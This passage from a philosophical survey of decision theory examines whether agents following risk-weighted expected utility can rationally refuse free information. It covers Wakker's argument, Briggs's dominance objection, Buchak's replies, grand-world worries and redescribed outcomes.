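An agent who refuses the 75 per cent test has the odds right and applies her rule correctly, so if refusing is a mistake, the mistake is in the rule. Wakker thinks refusing is a mistake, and he ends his paper by asking that any theory of how people should choose have them welcome all free information. He offers his result as a reason to accept independence. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* cites a similar argument by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who objected in 2009 to theories of ambiguity aversion because those theories imply that disliking information can be reasonable, which most economists would find absurd.

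### Does Wakker's argument add anything?

A defender of Allais's preferences can reverse Wakker's argument. It may be reasonable to prefer the sure 1,000 to L2 because even a small chance of ending up with nothing matters so much. If so, the same reason justifies refusing news that would lead one to choose L2. Wakker shows that the preferences and the refusals go together, but not whether we should accept both or neither.

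Three commentators discussed his paper the following year, and only Irving LaValle fully took his side. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, agrees that the argument challenges anyone who violates independence, but concludes that theorists who think such violations can be rational should look closely at the supposed proofs that declining free information is unreasonable. David Kelsey likes the idea that more information is always better, but thinks a theory should derive it from more basic assumptions, and knows of no suitable ones. In his reply, Wakker admits that his observation is somewhat trivial, since it amounts to saying that the agent prefers beforehand what she prefers beforehand.

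Sobel also narrows the argument's scope. Wakker has a single event settle both mixtures, as one ticket number settles both of Allais's lotteries. If each lottery has its own draw, an agent who would have refused the information may want it. The agent who averages a gamble's worst outcome and its expected utility would pay 45 not to learn whether her ticket was among the first eleven when choosing between L3 and L4. Suppose instead that she has a separate ticket for each lottery and can learn whether each is among the first eleven. If her L3 ticket is not, her L4 ticket still may be. She wants the news, because choosing after hearing it is worth 144 to her, while choosing L4 without it is worth 100. In the first pair, separate tickets make no difference, because L1 pays 1,000 whatever happens, and the agent with r(p) = p² still refuses. Wakker accepts that he has shown only that some situation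 exists in which a violator of independence refuses information.

An equivalence can still persuade someone who is unsure about Allais's lotteries. She may feel certain that paying to avoid free information is foolish, and Wakker then gives her a reason to accept independence. Much then depends on why paying seems foolish. Bradley and Steele give the natural reason, that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence. A resolute agent can do this, but she already welcomes free information. Because a sophisticated agent can't count on ignoring the evidence, this reason for thinking her foolish doesn't apply.

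The sophisticated agent refuses free information, but she doesn't ignore any evidence she already has. Bradley and Steele think that Good conflated the maxim that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence with the maxim that they should seek more whenever it is free. The sophisticated agent breaks only the second. The resolute agent obeys both, but after a good report from the 75 per cent test she acts as if she hadn't heard it.

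### Paying to end up worse off

A critic can also object that if the agent pays 0.05 to avoid the 75 per cent test, she does worse in every state than if she had taken the test and declined the bet whatever the result. After paying, she declines the bet and ends up with −0.05, whether she would have won or lost. She could have had 0 by taking the test and simply turning down the bet.

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, makes this charge against REU, arguing that agents who violate the sure-thing principle can adopt a strategy when another available strategy would have led to a better outcome in every possible state. In Briggs's example, the agent is paid to learn. Someone might, for instance, offer Allais's ticket holder 5 to hear whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If she accepted, she would then choose L2. L2 plus 5 is worth only 995.1 to her, so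 she refuses and takes 1,000. Accepting and still choosing L1 would have given her 1,005 on every ticket.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when an available one is better in every state, and that a naive REU agent makes such a choice. But she denies that the better strategy is available to a sophisticated agent. At the start, the ticket holder can choose only whether to hear the news. Once she has heard it, she can choose L1 but no longer wants to. She can never choose the whole sequence. Buchak compares her to someone buying baseball tickets without a discount coupon. He would be better off with the coupon wherever he sits, but he does nothing wrong by paying full price.

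Briggs replies that a strategy can be available even if it isn't available at any single time. The ticket holder can accept the 5, and she can choose L1 afterwards, so she can do both. Buchak answers that this conflicts with the picture of a person as a series of momentary selves, which is the reason for being sophisticated. On that picture, each self can influence later ones only as she might influence other people, by changing their options or incentives. Critics who want the agent to be sophisticated but also hold her to the better strategy need a view of agency that makes sense of both.

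Buchak examines what is left of the objection by treating the earlier and later selves as two players in a game. Her version uses Allais's lotteries, but the bet works the same way. The later self values her position after a good report.

| | Later self would decline after a good report | Later self would bet after a good report |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes the test | 0 for both | −0.094 for the earlier self, 0.125 for the later |
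| Earlier self pays to avoid the test | −0.05 for both | −0.05 for both |

The later self would bet, so the earlier self pays. Both get −0.05 when both could have had 0. On the standard view of such games, neither player is irrational, because each does as well as she can given what the other will do. Buchak thinks the same is true of the two selves. On her view, the person unfortunately ends up worse off over time, but neither self chooses badly. A minority of theorists think the players should jointly choose the better pair of actions. On their view, the two selves should be resolute, and the problem doesn't arise.

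Sophisticated people with ordinary preferences also pass up strategies that would be better whatever happened. Bradley and Steele use the example of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't jump overboard when he hears the sirens. He would rather be untied and stay on the ship, but he knows he wouldn't stay. Nobody thinks this choice is irrational.

But the sirens will drive Odysseus mad, whereas the REU agent protects herself against a later self who has made no mistake. That self has the same utilities and risk function, and more information. The real complaint behind Briggs's objection seems to be that it is odd for one rational self to have to guard against another when they agree about how good every outcome is. McClennen's point that an agent can care about the whole range of possible outcomes explains the conflict, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a rational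 agent's preferences shouldn't produce such a conflict.

Gustafsson (2022) defends expected utility theory with a related kind of argument in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In the classic money pump, an agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays to get A back, so she has A again but less money than she started with. Gustafsson thinks arguments of this general kind show that several axioms of expected utility theory, including independence, are requirements of rationality.

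The agent who pays to avoid the test pays at most 0.094 and then faces no further offers, so she loses less than the victim of a money pump that can run forever. But she can't use the common reply that an agent with foresight would avoid money pumps, because she pays as a result of her foresight, and a naive agent would take the test. The other common reply is that she could be resolute, but Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a section of the book. Even if that argument succeeds, Buchak can still say that the better strategy was never available to the sophisticated agent.

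In a 2015 paper, to which Buchak is also replying, Pettigrew makes a different dominance argument, one that doesn't depend on how an agent plans over time. He treats the value an agent gives an option as an estimate of how good its outcome will be. In Buchak's illustration, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or take a sure 50. The coin is fair, and a correct bet pays 100 and a wrong one 0. An expected-utility maximiser values all three options at 50, and an REU agent with r(p) = p² values them at 25, 25 and 50. However the coin lands, the expected-utility maximiser's estimate is off by 50 for each bet, for a total squared error of 5,000. The REU agent's is off by 75 for one bet and 25 for the other, for a total of 6,250.

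Buchak replies that the REU agent is ranking options as ways of pursuing her aims, not estimating what she will get, and that she cares more about what happens if things go badly. She will therefore care more about misjudging a bad result than a good one, so she has no reason to accept a measure that treats all errors alike. Buchak concedes that on her theory we can't see an agent as trying to estimate the values of options accurately in the usual sense. This concession matters, but the argument still counts against the REU agent only if we assume that errors about good and bad results are equally important.

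### Other agents who refuse free information

Other agents besides REU agents refuse free information, including some who follow expected utility theory. Good's theorem requires agents to be certain that they will update correctly. Neth considers agents who will update correctly but are not certain that they will.

In one of Neth's examples, someone will flip a coin of unknown bias twice, and Ann can bet on the second flip. An ordinary bet on either side gains or loses 1, and a risky one gains 2 or loses 10. She can watch the first flip before deciding. If it lands heads, the probability of a second head should rise to 2/3, so the ordinary bet on heads is worth 1/3 and the risky one −2. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact, become much too confident and take the risky bet. (Neth has her become 90 per cent confident, at which point the two bets look equally good,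 so she must in fact become slightly more confident than that.) Watching the first flip is therefore worth

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

to her, which is negative if ε is above 1/7. She should then refuse to watch.

Neth argues that a rational person should usually have some doubt that she will update correctly, since this is a claim about her future psychology and there is plenty of evidence that people often don't. Neth thinks such doubt may explain why some people avoid medical tests or try not to check their investments every day. They may expect to give small changes more weight than they now think they should.

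Ann can be perfectly rational when she refuses, but she refuses because she might make a mistake later. An agent who was certain that she would always update and choose correctly would never refuse for this reason. An REU agent with the same certainty could still refuse the 75 per cent test.

Agents with imprecise probabilities are more like the REU agent in this respect. Bradley and Steele describe two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and the rest are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A coin flip selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 1.

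Now someone offers to tell her which urn the coin selected. Whichever urn it is, her probability for black would then range from 0 to 1. If she judges each option by its lowest expected utility, she would value the bet at −1 and decline it. The news would turn a prospect worth 1 into one worth 0, so she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid it. Bradley and Steele compare her to a committee whose members all have precise probabilities. Each member would want the news if that member alone could decide how to bet afterwards, but they all prefer not to hear it when they know how the committee will decide.

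Bradley and Steele respond by recommending a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility according to every probability function in the agent's set. An agent who follows this rule may pay to avoid free evidence, but she never has to. REU, by contrast, requires the agent to refuse the 75 per cent test, because it ranks refusing strictly above taking it. The parallel holds for an ideally rational agent only if such an agent could have imprecise probabilities. If she could, and judged options by their lowest expected utility, then like the REU agent she would refuse without expecting to make any mistake.

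Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock raises a different question about the ideal agent. Someone who glances at the clock can't tell exactly what she has learned because her eyesight is limited, so she makes the losing bet. On the view of evidence behind the example, even a perfect reasoner with such eyesight could have good reason not to look. Those who think that an ideally rational agent always knows what her evidence is will reject the parallel.

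The remaining case involves infinitely many possibilities. On the usual theory of probability, if exactly one of an infinite list of possibilities must hold, their probabilities add up to 1. Neth notes that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found that agents whose probabilities don't meet this condition, called countable additivity, may avoid information. Such an agent can believe in a fair lottery over all the positive whole numbers, where each number has probability 0.

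Two independent draws from such a lottery show how this can go wrong. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the first number being larger than the second. She declines a bet that gains 1 if it is and loses 2 otherwise, because its expected value is −0.5. But whatever the second number is, only finitely many numbers are no larger than it, so if she learned it she would be certain that the first was larger and would bet. She can foresee this, and by her present probabilities betting whatever she learns is worth −0.5, so she does better not to learn the number. She makes no error in reasoning, so an ideally rational agent could also refuse the information, unless rationality requires countable additivity. The REU agent's refusals, by contrast, can arise with only three outcomes and ordinary probabilities.

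These parallels make it hard to treat "always welcome free information" as an axiom. Neth criticises arguments for expected utility theory that do so, since expected-utility maximisers can also be required to refuse information. But a critic of REU can restrict the demand to agents who have precise and countably additive probabilities, know what they have learned and are certain to respond to it correctly. Under Good's conditions, such agents never have reason to refuse if they maximise expected utility, but sometimes do if they follow REU. According to Neth, Buchak counts this difference as a serious drawback of her theory in her 2013 book.

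### One bet or many

The REU agent refuses one round of the 75 per cent test but would accept a hundred if she judged them as a single plan. The table shows that three independent rounds are enough for her to accept the plan, if she bets after every good report and declines after every bad one.

| Rounds | Expected utility | Chance of losing overall | REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 12.5 per cent | −0.094 |
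| 2 | 0.50 | 14.1 per cent | −0.007 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 13.7 per cent | +0.121 |

With three rounds, the expected gain is three times as large but an overall loss is hardly more likely.

She has to accept the three rounds together, though. If she could refuse each test when it came and learned the result of each bet straight away, she would be back in the original position before the last round and would refuse that test. Foreseeing this, she would treat the second round as the last and refuse its test too, and then refuse the first for the same reason.

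The outcome is different if an earlier bet is still undecided. Suppose she is waiting on a bet that she has a 75 per cent chance of winning and that is worth 0.125 to her. A free 75 per cent test of a second, independent bet would raise the value of her position to 0.160. She therefore welcomes the same test that she would pay to avoid if she had no other bet. Most people face other risks, so the outcome depends heavily on which of them the calculation includes.

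Thoma and Weisberg (2017) make this a general objection to REU in *Risk writ large*. They distinguish a small world, which describes a decision by a few simple outcomes such as 1,000 or nothing, from the grand world, which includes everything the agent cares about. In the grand world, winning 1,000 is a gamble over how the rest of her life will go. Replacing that gamble with its expected utility doesn't change how expected utility theory compares her options. It may change how REU compares them, because the finer outcomes have their own places in the ranking. Thoma and Weisberg argue that REU is by nature a theory about the grand world, while the examples that motivate it come from small worlds. They find that the model in Buchak's book is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse under one natural grand-world description of Allais's gambles.

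Even a single unrelated risk can make Allais's preferences disappear. If the ticket holder with r(p) = p² also has an even chance of inheriting 10,000, independent of the lottery, then L1 and the possible inheritance are together worth 3,500 to her, and L2 and the possible inheritance 3,540. She now prefers L2 to L1 and still prefers L4 to L3, as an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would. She no longer has a reason to avoid learning whether her ticket is among the first eleven, because she would choose L2 either way.

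Moving to the grand world therefore removes the refusal, but it also removes the preference that REU was supposed to explain. A defender can't use the preference in the small world to support REU and then use the grand world to dismiss the refusal. REU still produces both when the stakes are large compared with the agent's other risks. If the ticket holder might inherit only 100, she still prefers L1, by about 5, and refuses the news. REU may thus describe caution about a house or a career better than caution about a small bet, but in those cases the agent will also refuse some free information.

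In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to Thoma and Weisberg on the Allais preferences. One possible defence is that people may set unrelated risks aside when they decide. But an agent who did this with the tests would turn down three of them one at a time, though she would gladly accept all three together.

The objection also has a practical side, which LaValle raised in his 1989 comments. Without independence, an agent can't cut a decision tree short at a convenient point and put a single value on whatever comes after it. To be confident about her first choice, she would need to spell out her views about everything in the future that matters to her. Briggs likewise objects that REU agents lose a useful way of simplifying decisions, because the parts of a plan have no stable values. Buchak accepts that REU has some practical disadvantages, but thinks REU agents can still simplify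 their decisions in natural ways.

### Counting the risk as part of the outcome

Pettigrew keeps both expected utility theory and the cautious agent's choices by describing outcomes in more detail. Each outcome includes the option it came from, and therefore the risk she took to get it. The new utility is the old utility multiplied by the outcome's REU weight and divided by its probability.

If the plan is to take the 75 per cent test and bet after a good report, losing has a probability of 0.125 and a weight of 0.234, so its utility changes from −1 to −1.875. Winning has a probability of 0.375 and a weight of 0.141, so its utility changes from 1 to 0.375. With these new utilities, the plan's expected utility is −0.094, the same as its REU, and an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the test.

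Good's theorem applies only if learning doesn't change how good the outcomes are. Once the agent has heard a good report, betting is a simple gamble with a 75 per cent chance of success. If outcomes include only the remaining risk, winning is now worth 0.75 and losing −1.75, so she values the bet at 0.125 and takes it. The report has doubled the value of winning, so the information is not free in Good's sense and the case is not a counterexample to his theorem.

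If outcomes included the risk she faced at the start, even after she has heard the report, whether she would bet after a good report would depend on where the utility scale has its zero. On the original scale, winning would still be worth 0.375 and losing −1.875. Betting after a good report would be worth about −0.19, so she would decline, and the test would do her no harm. Subtracting 1 from every original utility changes none of her REU preferences, but the same calculation then gives −0.94 for betting and −1 for declining, so she would bet.

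Buchak raises the same problem for Pettigrew's utilities in general. In her example, a gamble has outcomes worth 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome ranks lowest. If we subtract 3 from the original utilities, the new ones are 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst outcome ranks lowest. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences over gambles, so we can't use either to determine how the agent ranks the redescribed outcomes. Buchak concludes that Pettigrew's utilities mix two attitudes that are better kept separate.

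The first way of redescribing outcomes avoids the conflict with Good's theorem, but it does so by treating information as a loss in exactly the cases where an REU agent would refuse it. Someone who learns who the villain is before reading a crime novel does lose something, but it is harder to see what the bettor loses, since a win pays the same and she need not enjoy it any less. LaValle also favours redescribing outcomes, for example to include regret. Wakker sympathises, but he takes seriously Machina's warning that outcomes described in this way become unmanageable.

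Redescription also weakens the case against the REU agent. Pettigrew thinks that her preferences can be rational, since on his view she maximises expected utility over more finely described outcomes, so he can't object to her refusals as such. Anyone who wants to object has to reject the redescription and say that the information was free.

### What each side must accept

Critics of REU have to say that Allais's preferences are irrational in someone for whom 2,000 is exactly twice as good as 1,000, even if she is right about all the probabilities. They also can't assume that information and options never hurt, because expected utility theory doesn't support that claim without further conditions. For example, if Ann thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of overreacting and will see the first flip anyway, her position is worth −0.13. Without the risky bet it would be worth 0.33, so she would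 pay up to 0.46 to have the bet removed.

Defenders of REU who favour resolute choice avoid the refusals, but they have to explain why an agent should decline a bet that she now prefers to take and that harms nobody. Those who favour sophisticated choice have to accept refusals of free abilities as well as free information. For example, the agent who will receive a 70 per cent test would pay 0.05 to stop someone raising the prize for winning from 1 to 1.1. She would end up with −0.05, although she could have accepted the larger prize, declined the bet and ended up with 0. Many people will find this harder to accept than paying to avoid a test, but a defender who accepts Buchak's answer about the test has no reason to reject it here.
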